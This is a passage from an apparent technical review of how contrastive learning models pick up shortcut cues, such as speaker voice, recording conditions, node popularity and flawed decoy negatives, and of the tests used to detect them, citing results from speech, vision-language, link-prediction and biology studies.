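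Other ways of lengthening the copy worked less well. Inserting common function words gave 81.72, below the original SimCSE, and inserting blank placeholders gave 83.08. If the gain came only from unequal lengths, all of these methods should have helped about equally, so repetition is probably also a better augmentation in general.

Wu and colleagues also tried to reduce length differences between anchors and negatives by filling each batch with sentences of similar length. Scores stayed between 81.92 and 83.00, about where they started. They attribute this to the smaller variety of comparisons within each group. Another likely reason is that their longest group held every sentence of eight or more words. Most sentences in their source, Wikipedia, are at least that long, so most negatives could still differ from the anchor in length. A finer grouping might still help.

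### The speaker's voice

Speech gives the clearest evidence that changing the negatives can remove a shared cue. Contrastive predictive coding, the method for which InfoNCE was invented, divides a recording into 10-millisecond steps. The model summarises the steps so far and uses the summary to pick out the true next steps from a set of candidates. The past and future of a recording have the same speaker, so if the negatives come from other people, the model can reject them by voice without recognising any speech sounds.

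Chung, Hsu and colleagues (2019) point out in *An Unsupervised Autoregressive Model for Speech Representation Learning* that when negatives come from the same recording as the true continuation, the model can't tell them apart by the speaker's voice, so it has to use what the speaker is saying.

Van den Oord, Li and Vinyals (2018) had already compared several sources of negatives in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding*. They used 100 hours of read English from 251 speakers and measured how well a linear readout recognised 41 phones, the basic sounds of speech.

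| Source of the negatives | Phone accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| Mixed speakers, current recording included | 64.6 |
| Same speaker, current recording included | 65.5 |
| Mixed speakers, current recording excluded | 57.3 |
| Same speaker, current recording excluded | 64.6 |
| Current recording only | 65.2 |

Accuracy is about seven points lower only when the negatives come from mixed speakers and exclude the current recording. Mixing speakers barely lowers it when the current recording is included. Each processor drew its negatives from a batch of eight recordings, so about one in eight came from the anchor's own recording if it drew them evenly. The model can't use voice to reject these negatives, so once it has rejected the other speakers, it can lower its loss further only by learning the sounds. A fairly small share of same-source negatives may therefore be enough to keep the model from relying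 on voice alone.

Chung and colleagues found smaller differences in their own version. Depending on how far ahead the model predicted, the phone error rate was 48.8% to 54.6% with nine negatives from other recordings in the batch, and 47.5% to 53.0% with nine from the same recording. They had already normalised the audio separately for each speaker, which removes some of the differences between voices, so there may have been less of a shortcut left to remove. *Unsupervised Speech Segmentation and Variable Rate Representation Learning* (2021) reports better phone and word boundaries with same-recording negatives on two speech collections. For phone boundaries, a standard segmentation score rose from 71.96 to 80.23 on one collection, but only from 86.3 to 86.73 on the other.

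The effect is much larger when the encoder's output can carry little information. In *Vector-quantized neural networks for acoustic unit discovery in the ZeroSpeech 2020 challenge*, van Niekerk, Nortje and Kamper (2020) replaced each output vector with the nearest of 512 standard codes, leaving at most 9 bits per step. They tested the codes with triples such as "beg" and "bag" from one speaker and "beg" from another. An error means that the second "beg" was closer to "bag" than to the first "beg", so guessing gives a 50% error rate.

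| Representation | Error on such triples (%) | Speaker accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Spectrogram, no training | 27.0 | 98.9 |
| Codes, negatives from mixed speakers | 36.2 | 80.3 |
| Codes, negatives from the same speaker | 13.4 | 47.4 |
| Vectors without codes, same-speaker negatives | 16.4 | 99.7 |

When the negatives come from mixed speakers, the codes are worse at telling the words apart than the raw spectrogram, because much of their small capacity is used to encode the voice. With negatives from the same speaker, the error falls by almost two-thirds.

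The last row shows that a cue can remain in the features even when the loss no longer rewards it. Without the codes, a small neural network could still identify the speaker almost perfectly. This need not contradict Robinson and colleagues' Proposition 2, by which an optimal encoder suppresses such a cue, because the proposition assumes unlimited negatives and these models had 17 per prediction. Apparently, the models discarded information about the voice only when the codes limited how much the features could hold.

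### The recording behind the voice

Contrastive training for speaker recognition usually takes matching pairs from the same stretch of speech. The two segments share a speaker, but also a room, a microphone and background noise, so a model can match them by the recording conditions instead of the voice.

VoxCeleb2, the standard training set for speaker recognition, has 5,994 speakers in 145,569 recordings. SimCLR models for speaker recognition are commonly trained with 255 negatives per anchor. If the recordings were evenly divided among speakers, only about one anchor in 24 would have a negative from the same speaker, and about one in 570 would have a negative from the same recording. The encoder can therefore identify nearly every positive by either the voice or the room, so the loss does little to favor encoding the voice over the room.

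*Self-Supervised Learning for Speaker Recognition* (2026), a review with its own experiments, measured how much this matters using the equal error rate. This is the error rate at the threshold where a system accepts impostors as often as it rejects the right person. An untrained network has an equal error rate of 42.05%.

| Training | Equal error rate (%) |
|---|---|
| SimCLR, no augmentation | 23.11 |
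| SimCLR, added noise and echo | 9.05 |
| SimCLR, added noise and echo, positives from other recordings | 3.66 |
| Trained on speaker labels, no augmentation | 2.33 |
| Trained on speaker labels, added noise and echo | 2.95 |

As with colour, the augmentation that greatly helps the contrastive model slightly hurts the one trained on labels. Added noise and echo remove much of the recording cue, but artificial acoustics don't cover all the ways real recordings differ. Taking the positive from another recording of the same person cuts the remaining error by about 60%, but this requires knowing who is speaking, which defeats the purpose of training without labels. The other recording also adds real variety in the person's voice, so removing the recording cue probably doesn't account for all of the improvement.

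Lepage and Dehak (2025), in *SSPS*, look for positives from the same speaker in a different recording, without using labels. After some ordinary training, they cluster all the speech segments by their vectors and replace the usual positive with a segment from a neighbouring cluster. They assume that the encoder groups segments first by recording and then by speaker, as *Self-Supervised Frameworks for Speaker Verification via Bootstrapped Positive Sampling* (2025) also describes. If so, a cluster mostly holds segments from one recording, and its nearest neighbours are likely to hold other recordings of the same person.

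The results varied with the number of clusters as this assumption predicts. With 150,000 clusters, about as many as there are recordings, taking the positive from the anchor's own cluster lowered the error only from 9.41% to 8.29%. Such a positive would mostly come from the same recording. With 25,000 clusters, the error fell to 7.30% with positives from the anchor's own cluster and to 5.80% with positives from the nearest neighbouring cluster. Choosing positives by true label gave 3.93%. With a larger encoder, the method cut SimCLR's error from 6.30% to 2.57%, compared with 1.72% when positives were chosen by label.

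The method can find only positives that the encoder already places near the anchor. If the recording cue has driven two recordings of the same person far apart, the method never pairs them. The shortcut has done the most damage in these cases, and missing them probably explains part of the remaining gap between this method and using true labels.

### Compression, visible text and fixed surroundings

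Files can also carry traces that no person would notice. In audio-visual synchronisation, a model must estimate how far a soundtrack is shifted relative to the pictures. Iashin, Xie and colleagues (2022) reported in *Sparse in Space and Time* that audio and video compression can leave artefacts that let a model solve this task artificially. If the artefacts follow a regular pattern in time, a model that can read the time from both the pictures and the sound can compare the two without checking whether a drumstick hits the drum when the bang is heard. The paper's model chose among possible shifts instead of comparing pairs, but a contrastive version would have the same weakness, because the two times match in aligned clips and differ in shifted ones. The remedy is to encode the files in a way that leaves no such pattern. Changing the negatives would not help, because the task requires them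 to be shifted clips.

Web captions often repeat words that appear in the image, as with a book cover or an advertisement. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023), Lin, He and colleagues found text in about half of the images in LAION-2B, a public collection of some two billion captioned images. They trained CLIP models on subsets chosen by how much the captions repeated this text. When the captions repeated it, the models readily learned to match images by spelling, and their general ability to connect pictures with language suffered. The repeated text is a naturally occurring counterpart of the matching numbers that Bleeker and colleagues added to images and captions.

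The fix is to filter out pairs whose captions copy text visible in the image. Curators often keep the pairs that an existing CLIP model scores as similar. This can make the problem worse, because a model that matches by spelling gives copied captions high scores.

A third case comes from sequences of states, such as the positions in a puzzle. A common way to learn which states are close in time is to treat two states from the same sequence as a positive pair and states from other sequences as negatives. In Sokoban, a game about pushing boxes around a warehouse, the walls differ between levels but never move within one. An encoder can therefore match states by their walls alone, without representing the boxes or the player. Ziarko, Bortkiewicz and colleagues (2025) describe this failure in *Contrastive Representations for Temporal Reasoning*. They remove the cue by also drawing negatives from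 the anchor's own sequence, the same remedy that works for voices in speech. These negatives have the same walls as the anchor, so the encoder has to learn how the state changes over time.

The walls still matter to the perfect score because, like sentence length in the example with shuffled words, they can affect how informative another property is. A wall between two squares makes them far apart in moves, however close they look. Same-sequence negatives remove the reward for using the walls as a label, but not the reward for using them to judge distance.

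### When the shared trace is useful

In all these cases, the encoder can use any property that an anchor shares more often with its match than with its negatives. Such a cue is easy to remove only if some change alters it without altering the wanted content. Colour met this condition, since a recoloured dog is still clearly a dog. But in their later work on feature suppression, Chen and colleagues warn that known augmentations may not fully separate other competing features.

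Removing a shared cue can hurt a model if a later task needs that cue. Random recolouring, for example, would hurt a model used by a shop to match paint. Drawing negatives from the same recording suits speech recognition, but it would remove the training incentive to tell voices apart, which speaker recognition depends on. A CLIP model trained without captions that match the text visible in images may be worse at reading street signs.

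The encoder often retains information that the loss doesn't reward, so less is lost to later tasks. Chen and colleagues added random rotations to SimCLR's augmentations and tested whether a small network could tell how far an image had been turned. The network's accuracy was 25.6% using the output of the projection head, which the loss is computed from, about the same as guessing among four angles. Accuracy was 67.6% using the preceding layer, which later tasks use, so that layer had kept much of the rotation information but not all of it.

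Chung and colleagues avoided choosing what to discard by dropping the negatives and training a network to predict the spectrum of a future moment directly, which requires information about both the voice and the speech sounds. The network's lowest phone error was 33.5%, compared with 42.1% for their best contrastive model. Its best equal error rate on speaker verification was 3.43%, compared with 5.00%. However, predicting every detail means the network also has to represent parts of the signal that aren't useful.

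Designers can also remove a trace after training. *Analyzing Speaker Information in Self-Supervised Models to Improve Zero-Resource Speech Processing* (2021) found that contrastive predictive coding stores speaker information largely in the average of its features over a recording. Standardising the features removed most of it and improved the discovery of speech sounds. *Regularizing Contrastive Predictive Coding for Speech Applications* (2023) instead added a penalty during training, which cut the accuracy of speaker identification from 77.0% to 38.8%. Users who need the speaker's identity can skip the standardisation, but the penalty affects everyone who uses the encoder.

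## Cues that reveal which examples are negatives

A model can also reject negatives without comparing them with anything, if the negatives look different from real examples. Suppose a model learns to match questions with answers, and the wrong answers in its training data all come from a website that uses American spelling, while the right ones come from a British site. The model can reject every answer that contains "color" without reading the question.

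The density ratio describes this exactly. Let real pairs $(x,y)$ have density $p(x,y)$, and suppose the designer makes negatives by keeping $x$ and drawing a new $y$ from some distribution $q$. Then

$$\frac{p(x,y)}{p(x)\,q(y)}=\frac{p(y)}{q(y)}\cdot\frac{p(y\mid x)}{p(y)}.$$

The factor $p(y\mid x)/p(y)$ measures how well $y$ fits $x$, which is what the designer wants the model to learn. The factor $p(y)/q(y)$ depends on $y$ alone and is 1 only if the negatives have the same distribution as the real partners. SimCLR and CLIP meet this condition automatically, because each of their negatives is the correct partner of another item in the batch. The condition can fail when designers take negatives from elsewhere or manufacture them, and the model can then use $y$ alone to help identify negatives.

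A flaw in the negatives affects what the model learns if it is in the training set, but only the model's score if it is in the test set. Designers often use the same procedure to make both sets of negatives. When that procedure leaves a cue, the model learns it in training and scores higher by using it in the test, so the flaw is easy to miss.

### Popular nodes in a network

In link prediction, a model receives a network, such as a set of friendships or citations, and predicts which missing links are real. The usual benchmark hides some real links and mixes them with unconnected pairs of nodes picked at random. The score is the AUC, the probability that the model ranks a real link above a random unconnected pair, which is 0.5 for random guessing.

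Aiyappa and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit degree bias in the link prediction task*, found that picking the nodes in negative examples at random favours methods that look only at a node's degree, the number of links it has. This is because a node with many links appears in many real links, while random picking gives every node the same chance of appearing in a negative example.

In a hypothetical network of 1,000 people, 100 popular people have 18 friends each and the other 900 have two each. The friendships are otherwise random. Popular people make up a tenth of the network but account for half of all friendship ends, since 100 × 18 equals 900 × 2.

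| Pair | Share of friendships | Share of random pairs | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both popular | 25% | 1% | 25 |
| One popular | 50% | 18% | 2.8 |
| Neither popular | 25% | 81% | 0.31 |

In this network, scoring each pair by the product of the two people's degrees gives an AUC of 0.80 without any information about who knows whom. No method could do better here, because the ratios in the last column are proportional to that product. Uniform noise similarly rewarded a word-vector model for learning word frequency.

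Negatives can be even easier to spot in real networks. According to *degree bias in link prediction*, a web summary of the research, the product of two nodes' degrees (their numbers of links) reaches an AUC of 0.94 on a network of scientific citations, 0.93 on protein interactions and 0.99 on drug interactions. On the citation network, it predicts who cites whom without any information about the papers' subjects. In networks with very uneven degrees, the product beat BUDDY, an advanced method that also uses neighbourhoods and distances.

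Aiyappa and colleagues used 27 models and 95 networks to compare the benchmark with the more practical task of recommending new connections for a given node. In about 70% of the networks, more than 60% of the benchmark's top models were not among the best at recommending connections.

The remedy is to pick both nodes in each negative pair with probability proportional to their degree. In the example, the negatives then have the same 25/50/25 split as the friendships, and the AUC of the degree product falls to about 0.5. On the real networks, the corrected benchmark agreed better with the recommendation task.

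The usual negatives affect more than testing: training with them also makes the learned features worse. The team trained graph neural networks, which compute a vector for each node from its neighbourhood, with the usual negatives and with the corrected ones. For every network they tried, the corrected negatives produced vectors that were better at revealing communities.

The correction removes more than the artificial bias that the web summary describes. In the example, a randomly chosen popular person really is nine times as likely as anyone else to be a given person's friend. The correction also hides this difference, which might be useful to a system that recommends friends from the whole network.

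### Receptors from another laboratory

T cells, part of the immune system, recognise infected cells when a receptor on the T cell binds to a short piece of protein called an epitope. If researchers could predict from a receptor's sequence which epitope it binds, this would help with vaccines, diagnostics and cancer treatment. Experiments have identified many pairs that bind but very few that definitely don't, so researchers construct negatives.

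Researchers can make negatives by shuffling the known pairs, so that each T-cell receptor is paired with another receptor's epitope, or by pairing the epitopes with "background" receptors from broad sequencing experiments. Dens, Laukens and colleagues (2023), in *The pitfalls of negative data bias for the T-cell epitope specificity challenge*, explain that background receptors are risky because the positives and negatives then come from different experiments and laboratories, and often from people of different ethnicities in different parts of the world. A model can learn to recognise the source of a receptor and ignore the epitope.

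Dens and colleagues tested this on PanPep, a model trained with background receptors as negatives. Its developers had reported an AUC of 0.708 on epitopes absent from its training data. When Dens and colleagues kept the binding pairs from that test but made the negatives by shuffling, the AUC fell to 0.492. On another collection with shuffled negatives it was 0.541, even though 57.7% of the binding pairs were in PanPep's training data.

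Some receptors recognise several epitopes, so shuffling can produce pairs that really do bind. This lowers the AUC, but probably not by enough to explain the drop. If PanPep's true AUC were 0.708 and it scored these accidental binders like other binding pairs, about 80% of the shuffled pairs would have to bind for the AUC to fall to 0.541. The developers answered the criticism in *Reply to: The pitfalls of negative data bias for the T-cell epitope specificity challenge* (Gao, Gao and Dong, 2023), where they count how many epitopes each receptor in the unseen-epitope data binds.

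Dens and colleagues also cite an experiment without this problem, in which another team built decoy data where no true binding was possible. A model trained with background receptors still did better than chance, so the receptors alone must have contained a cue.

Researchers still disagree about which negatives to use. *Modeling TCR-Epitope Recognition Specificity*, a review of the field, notes that using background receptors as negatives resembles the practical task of finding the few receptors in a patient's sample that bind a given epitope. Very few background receptors bind any particular epitope, so few of these negatives are mislabeled. *Computational immunogenicity prediction for mRNA vaccines* describes both methods as biased and reports that the choice between them materially changes measured accuracy.

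The argument from realism is sound only if the binders come from the same source as the background. In a patient's sample, the same laboratory has processed every receptor, so a model that has learned to tell laboratories apart cannot use that difference to identify binders.

### Molecules selected to be different

Drug researchers have a similar problem when they train models to predict which molecules bind to a protein. DUD-E, a widely used collection, covers 102 proteins and contains 22,886 molecules known to bind to one of them (actives), plus over a million decoys as negatives. Its makers chose decoys that resembled the actives in physical properties but had a different arrangement of atoms. Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, suspected that this selection rule had left a recognisable pattern.

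For each protein, researchers trained a neural network on three-dimensional models of molecules sitting in the protein's binding site. The average AUC on new molecules was 0.98. When they trained the same kind of network with a single dummy atom in place of the protein, the average was again 0.98, and the two results for a given protein differed by 0.001 on average. Training with the protein and removing it only during the test also made almost no difference.

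The networks were evidently not using the fit between molecule and protein, but this alone doesn't prove that the decoys were flawed. Each network dealt with a single protein, and whether a molecule binds to one fixed protein depends only on the molecule. A network could therefore learn something true about binding without using any information about the protein. It could also score well because the actives in the test set resemble those in the training set, which Chen, Cruz and colleagues call analogue bias. They attribute the high scores to both analogue bias and the decoys.

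Another collection was designed to reduce the decoy bias by using actives of the other 101 proteins as each protein's decoys. This is close to shuffling, since every molecule in the collection is an active for some protein. The decoys chosen for each protein are those that a docking program predicted would bind to it most strongly, which also makes them harder to reject.

### Mismatches that are too easy

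When the negatives have the same distribution as the real partners, a model cannot identify a negative pair from either half alone. It may still detect the mismatch easily by comparing the two halves, using a cue unrelated to what the designer wanted it to learn.

Google trained its language model BERT partly on deciding whether the second of two passages followed the first in the original text or was picked at random from elsewhere in the collection. The task was meant to teach BERT how sentences connect. But a random passage usually has a different topic, so BERT could usually tell the two cases apart by comparing topics.

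Lan and colleagues made this criticism in 2019 when they introduced ALBERT, a smaller relative of BERT. For negatives, they used two consecutive passages in reverse order, so the positive and negative examples had the same topic. A model trained on BERT's task did little better than guessing at detecting reversed passages, while a model trained to detect them did BERT's task fairly well.

CLIP has a similar weakness with word order. In *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words*, Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues (2022) asked models to match a picture to one of two captions, such as "the horse is eating the grass" and "the grass is eating the horse". CLIP chose correctly 63% of the time, and 62% when the captions differed in which adjective described which object. Guessing would give 50% on both tests. In two further tests, CLIP picked the original caption over four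 reordered versions 46% and 59% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, so CLIP isn't completely insensitive to word order.

They then tested whether retrieval, the task on which researchers usually judge these models, requires word order. They shuffled the words in every caption and measured how well the models could still match captions to images. In another test, they cut the images into nine pieces and rearranged them. Most models matched captions to images almost as well in both tests as they had with the original captions and images.

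Yuksekgonul and colleagues argue that contrastive training does little to make CLIP learn word order, because it rewards the same ability as retrieval. Word order would be needed only if a batch contained two captions with the same words arranged differently, and ordinary collections contain very few such pairs. If one anchor in 10,000 has such a caption in its batch and the two captions are otherwise tied, using word order lowers that anchor's loss by at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats. Averaged over all anchors, the reduction is at most about 0.00007 nats.

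The shuffling experiment used models that had already been trained, so it supports this explanation only indirectly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues cite more direct evidence from Tejankar and colleagues (2021), who trained contrastive image-and-text models on unordered lists of words instead of captions. These models recognised objects about as well as models trained on captions.

CLIP's encoders may still contain some of the missing information. *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally* (2025) places the problem in the comparison between images and text rather than in either encoder. Here too, a readout from one encoder could find information that a direct comparison misses.

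Dense retrieval has a related problem. Search engines that use it represent each query and document as a vector and return the documents closest to the query. Contriever, a well-known model of this type, was trained contrastively. *Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (2025) compares a retriever's scores for pairs of documents that differ in controlled ways. Its title names three biases that can outrank factual evidence: preferences for short documents, information near the beginning, and literal matches with the query.

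Easy negatives could explain the literal bias. A random document rarely contains the name in a query, so a model can reject most negatives by checking for the name, without assessing whether the document answers the question. But a test of trained retrievers can't establish this, and the other two biases may have different causes, such as the way the training documents were written or cut into passages.

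### Which distinctions an audio corpus teaches

Naming a property in the captions isn't enough to make an encoder learn it. Tonmoy's audio encoder became worse at recognising emotion after training on spoken words, and it didn't recover when trained on recordings whose captions named emotions.

Emotion accuracy recovered from 21.1% to 50.8% after a short round of fine-tuning on CREMA-D, a much smaller collection of 7,442 recordings in which 91 actors say the same twelve sentences in six emotional tones. Keyword accuracy fell only from 89.4% to 84.5%, so the encoder had enough capacity to represent both words and emotion. With only twelve sentences, the words can't identify a recording. If the sentences are about equally common, a batch of 128 contains about ten or eleven negatives with the same sentence as the anchor, and the encoder needs something else, such as tone of voice, to reject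 them.

Tonmoy acknowledges that some of the improvement in this comparison may come from training on recordings similar to the test, because the emotion test, RAVDESS, also uses actors speaking fixed sentences. The experiment that replaced 25,392 different captions with 16 describing the tone of voice is better evidence because it changed only the captions, not the audio. Accuracy rose by 8.9 points on RAVDESS, but by only 1.9 points, from 20.4% to 22.3%, on IEMOCAP, a test with improvised speech. The IEMOCAP gain did appear in all three runs.

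Tonmoy proposes predicting what a model will learn from a collection by measuring the share of anchors whose exact caption also appears in a sample of negatives. This share was 55.6% for CREMA-D, 3.8% for the recordings with varied captions, and 98% after the captions were reduced to 16. The statistic may also explain why grouping similar scenes hadn't helped, since the grouping made the captions in a batch more alike but rarely identical.

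The statistic probably can't predict which property an encoder will learn. A collection with 16 captions that each named an animal would have just as many repeats but would teach the encoder about animals. Emotion accuracy rose because emotion was the only difference left between the captions. Repeated captions indicate that few differences remain, but someone still has to check which ones.

Tonmoy also suggests, without testing it, that mixing a controlled collection like CREMA-D into a large ordinary one could cancel the controlled collection's benefit. Most of the negatives would then come from the ordinary recordings, which the encoder can reject by their content. If so, designers would have to keep the controlled recordings in their own batches.

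### Altered captions that give themselves away

Ordinary batches rarely contain two captions with the same words in a different order, but a program can produce them. Yuksekgonul and colleagues used one to train NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned with altered captions as extra negatives. The program swapped nouns, adjectives, verbs or whole phrases, turning a caption about a horse eating grass beside a zebra drinking water into one about a zebra eating grass beside a horse drinking water. The researchers also filled the batches with similar-looking images.

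Accuracy rose from 63% to 81% on the relation test. On the two tests with reordered captions, it rose from 46% to 86% and from 59% to 91%. There was little loss on ordinary tasks.

Captions altered to serve as negatives often read badly. Swapping words at random can produce a caption in which grass eats a horse, and replacing words can produce one in which bears play in soda. *SugarCrepe* (Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested whether these flaws were enough to identify the wrong captions. It used two text-only models, one rating plausibility and the other grammar, and chose the caption with the higher rating. On nine of ten existing tests, one of these models did better than the best of 17 CLIP models.

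A high score on those tests is therefore poor evidence that a model has learned how captions describe images. The low scores of ordinary CLIP models are still meaningful, because these models did badly even though an easy cue was available. Their training had done little to reward using it.

NegCLIP is different because its training negatives came from the same kind of program as the test negatives. Hsieh and colleagues fine-tuned CLIP with several types of altered caption and tested it on old-style negatives and on their own cleaner ones. The table shows accuracy in per cent, and chance is 50. "Plain" means fine-tuning on the same images without altered captions.

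| Altered captions used in training | Old-style test, plain | Old-style test, altered | Cleaner test, plain | Cleaner test, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One word replaced | 77.1 | 94.5 | 84.8 | 88.3 |
| Two words swapped | 68.8 | 94.5 | 70.8 | 76.2 |
| "No" or "not" added | 61.2 | 99.5 | 85.6 | 85.8 |

In the first two rows, each test uses the same type of change as the training. In the last row, the cleaner test adds an object or a property to the caption instead, because Hsieh and colleagues thought words like "no" were impossible to hide.

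The clearest sign of a learned trace is that the model became almost perfect at rejecting captions with a negation but gained almost nothing on any other type of change. Since a negation appeared in nearly every altered caption and few real ones, the text encoder could succeed by placing every caption with a negation far from all image vectors. It would then probably also place a correct caption, such as "a kitchen with no people", far from its matching image.

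Training on captions with replaced or swapped words taught the model something useful, but much less than the old tests suggested. The cleaner test leaves less room for improvement in the first row, but that explains only a small part of the difference. People score about 95% on the old replacement test and 99% on the cleaner one. Training with altered captions closed nearly all of the gap to human accuracy on the old test, but only about a quarter of it on the cleaner one.

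### Negatives written by a language model

Hsieh and colleagues made their cleaner negatives in three stages. They first asked ChatGPT to change a caption so that it described a different scene but stayed grammatical and sensible, for example by replacing "sitting" with "standing" in "a man sitting in front of a laptop computer".

People then compared each new caption with its image and removed the captions that were still correct, because a small change often leaves a caption true. For example, if a picture shows a man and a girl on a sofa, changing "child" to "girl" does not make the caption wrong.

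ChatGPT's captions were more natural than the old ones, but text-only models could still detect some difference between them and the originals. In the last stage, the researchers removed this difference by discarding examples. For each example, they subtracted the wrong caption's plausibility and grammar scores from the correct caption's. They grouped the examples into cells by these two differences, and paired each cell with the one where both differences had the opposite sign. They then discarded examples at random from the larger cell of each pair until both had the same number. After this, choosing the more plausible or more grammatical caption was right about half the time.

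On the final 7,512 examples, both text-only models scored between 49% and 50%. The filtering guarantees this result for these two models, so it doesn't rule out other cues in the text. People wrote the correct captions and ChatGPT wrote the wrong ones, so a model that could recognise ChatGPT's style might still do better than chance.

CLIP still had trouble with swapped words on the cleaner test. None of the 17 models scored above 68% on captions with two objects swapped, while people scored 99%.

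A slight difference in style would matter more in training than in this test, because a model trained on millions of ChatGPT's wrong captions could learn their style, whereas CLIP has seen few captions labelled as wrong. One precaution is to have the same language model rewrite the correct captions too, without changing their meaning. Both kinds of caption would then have a similar style, which would bring the density ratio $p(y)/q(y)$ closer to 1. It wouldn't be exactly 1, because some changes of content also make a caption less plausible, such as replacing a horse eating grass with a horse holding a tennis racket.

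## Tests for shortcuts in ordinary training data

Researchers know what the shortcut is when they plant digits or numbers in their training data. They don't know in advance which shortcuts a collection of photographs or web pages contains, so they have to suspect a cue, such as length or popularity, and then test for it.

The training loss doesn't show whether an encoder has learned a shortcut, because an encoder that matches by the cue can reach the same loss as one that matches by content. In the experiments on coloured shapes, encoders with lower loss did worse on shape. Loss on held-out data doesn't show it either, because the held-out pairs usually come from the same procedure as the training pairs and contain the same cue. Five kinds of test are more informative, though each tests for something narrower than whether the model has learned a shortcut.

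### Restricted baselines

A restricted baseline is a scoring rule that uses only the suspected cue. If it scores well, a high score on the task is not evidence that a model understands the content.

One baseline scores the candidates without the anchor, as the text-only models did with altered captions. Researchers have used the same idea in natural language inference, where a model must decide whether a statement follows from a premise. The review *Challenges and Prospects in Vision and Language Research* reports that a model without access to the premise does significantly better than always guessing the most common answer. If the negatives are the correct partners of other anchors, as in CLIP, this baseline should score at chance, so it must be given the cue from both halves of the pair, such as the lengths of a question and an answer.

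In *Towards Better Evaluation for Dynamic Link Prediction*, Poursafaei, Huang and colleagues (2022) tested whether past links alone are enough to predict future links in a changing network, such as who will email whom. Their baseline, EdgeBank, stores every pair that has been linked before and predicts links only for those pairs, so it needs no training.

The test of EdgeBank covered 13 network datasets and used the usual negatives, which keep one end of a real link and pick the other at random. EdgeBank's AUC was 0.95 on Reddit posts, 0.91 on Wikipedia edits and 0.90 on airline flights. On LastFM, a record of who listened to which songs, it scored 0.84, while four of the five neural networks scored between 0.50 and 0.73. The fifth, CAWN, which follows chains of past links, scored 0.97.

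EdgeBank does well when real links often recur and random pairs have rarely been linked before. It scored only 0.54 on phone-proximity data from a student dormitory network of 74 people. About 83% of all possible ordered pairs in that network were linked at some point, so knowing whether a pair was linked before hardly helps distinguish real links from random pairs. *Base3* (2025) describes EdgeBank as a widely used baseline.

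A high baseline score shows that the cue is available, but not that a trained model uses it. CAWN could have reached 0.97 on LastFM by memorising pairs or by learning something better. A low baseline score doesn't rule out a shortcut either, because a cue can be weak alone but useful when combined with another.

### Matched negatives

Testers can check whether a trained model depends on a cue by choosing negatives that match the positive on that cue. The cue then can't separate the positive from the negatives, so a model that relied on it loses accuracy.

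Poursafaei and colleagues did something close to this with "historical" negatives, which are pairs that were linked during the training period but aren't linked at the time of the test. The table gives AUCs with both kinds of negative. TGN is a neural network that keeps a memory for each node.

| Network and method | Random negatives | Historical negatives |
|---|---|---|
| Reddit, EdgeBank | 0.95 | 0.51 |
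| LastFM, EdgeBank | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| LastFM, CAWN | 0.97 | 0.40 |
| LastFM, TGN | 0.73 | 0.77 |
| Online course, EdgeBank | 0.55 | 0.29 |

With old pairs as negatives, CAWN went from far ahead of TGN on LastFM to far behind it. Its AUC of 0.40 means it usually ranked the old pairs above the real links, although its results varied a lot between runs (standard deviation 0.12). Across the networks, CAWN's performance was also the most strongly correlated with EdgeBank's, and it dropped the most with the harder negatives. DyRep's performance was the least correlated with EdgeBank's and dropped the least with historical negatives. This fits the idea that CAWN relies heavily on memory, but the comparison covers only five models.

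Historical negatives don't match the real links exactly on past occurrence, because all of the negatives have been linked before and some of the real links are new. Past occurrence can now point to the wrong answer, which explains how EdgeBank could score 0.29 on the online course data, well below chance. A fair match would give the negatives the same share of previously linked pairs as the real links. Otherwise, part of a model's drop in score comes from using evidence that helps in practice.

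Changing the negatives can also introduce a new cue. *New Perspectives on the Evaluation of Link Prediction Algorithms for Dynamic Graphs* (2023) tests negatives whose destination never appears in the test period. A simple popularity rule scores all of these negatives at zero, so no real link can score lower than they do.

Matched negatives may also be harder for reasons unrelated to the cue. For example, sentences of the same length may be more alike in subject. The drop therefore needs to be compared with the drop for a method that can't use the cue.

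### Linear readouts

Testers can use linear readout to measure how well a network represents both the suspected cue and the feature that later users need, then compare each score with an untrained network's score. A network of the same design trained with labels gives a rough upper reference for the needed feature's score.

If training has greatly raised the score for the cue but barely raised the score for the intended feature, it is reasonable to suspect a shortcut. But the intended feature may be hard to learn, or the encoder may represent it in a form that a linear classifier can't decode.

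A high score for the cue doesn't show that the model uses it to match pairs. In the speech experiments of van Niekerk and colleagues, the encoder's vectors identified the speaker even when the voice could not have helped to reject any negative. Testing whether the model uses the cue requires changing the cue and checking whether the model's choices change.

### Cue-conflict tests

In a cue-conflict test, the cue matches one candidate and the content matches another. Geirhos and colleagues gave pictures of one object the surface texture of another and found that image classifiers trained on ImageNet tended to classify the images by texture. For a contrastive model, the anchor might be a brown dog and the candidates a white dog and a brown horse. If the model chooses the horse, colour has influenced the choice more than shape.

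In *SpurAudio*, Abu Ayoub, Tukan and Mualem (2026) built a similar test for sounds. They mixed foreground sounds, such as coughing, with unrelated backgrounds, such as a vacuum cleaner, that were 8 decibels quieter. Annotators checked 50,116 mixtures, of which 16,378 were kept. A model is given one or five labelled examples of each foreground sound and has to classify new ones. In the ordinary version, the new examples have the same backgrounds as the labelled ones. In the harder version, the backgrounds change and may also occur with other foreground sounds, so a new cough can have the same background as the labelled example of a pig sound.

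Many methods with similar accuracy on the ordinary version did much worse on the harder one, including some built on large pretrained audio encoders. The researchers also tested the foreground sounds alone to check that the backgrounds were responsible. These tests measured the whole system, so they don't separate problems that arose in contrastive pretraining from those that arose in learning from a handful of labelled examples.

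Conflict tests show more directly than readouts that a cue affects decisions, but their examples can be unlike anything in training, such as a horse-shaped object with the texture of a brick wall. A mistake on such an example may be weak evidence of how the model handles ordinary photographs. The best comparison for each conflicting example is an equally altered one in which the cue and the content agree.

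### Attribution of similarity scores

Attribution methods divide a model's score among the parts of its input. A similarity score depends on two inputs, so these methods must divide it among pairs of parts, with one part from each input.

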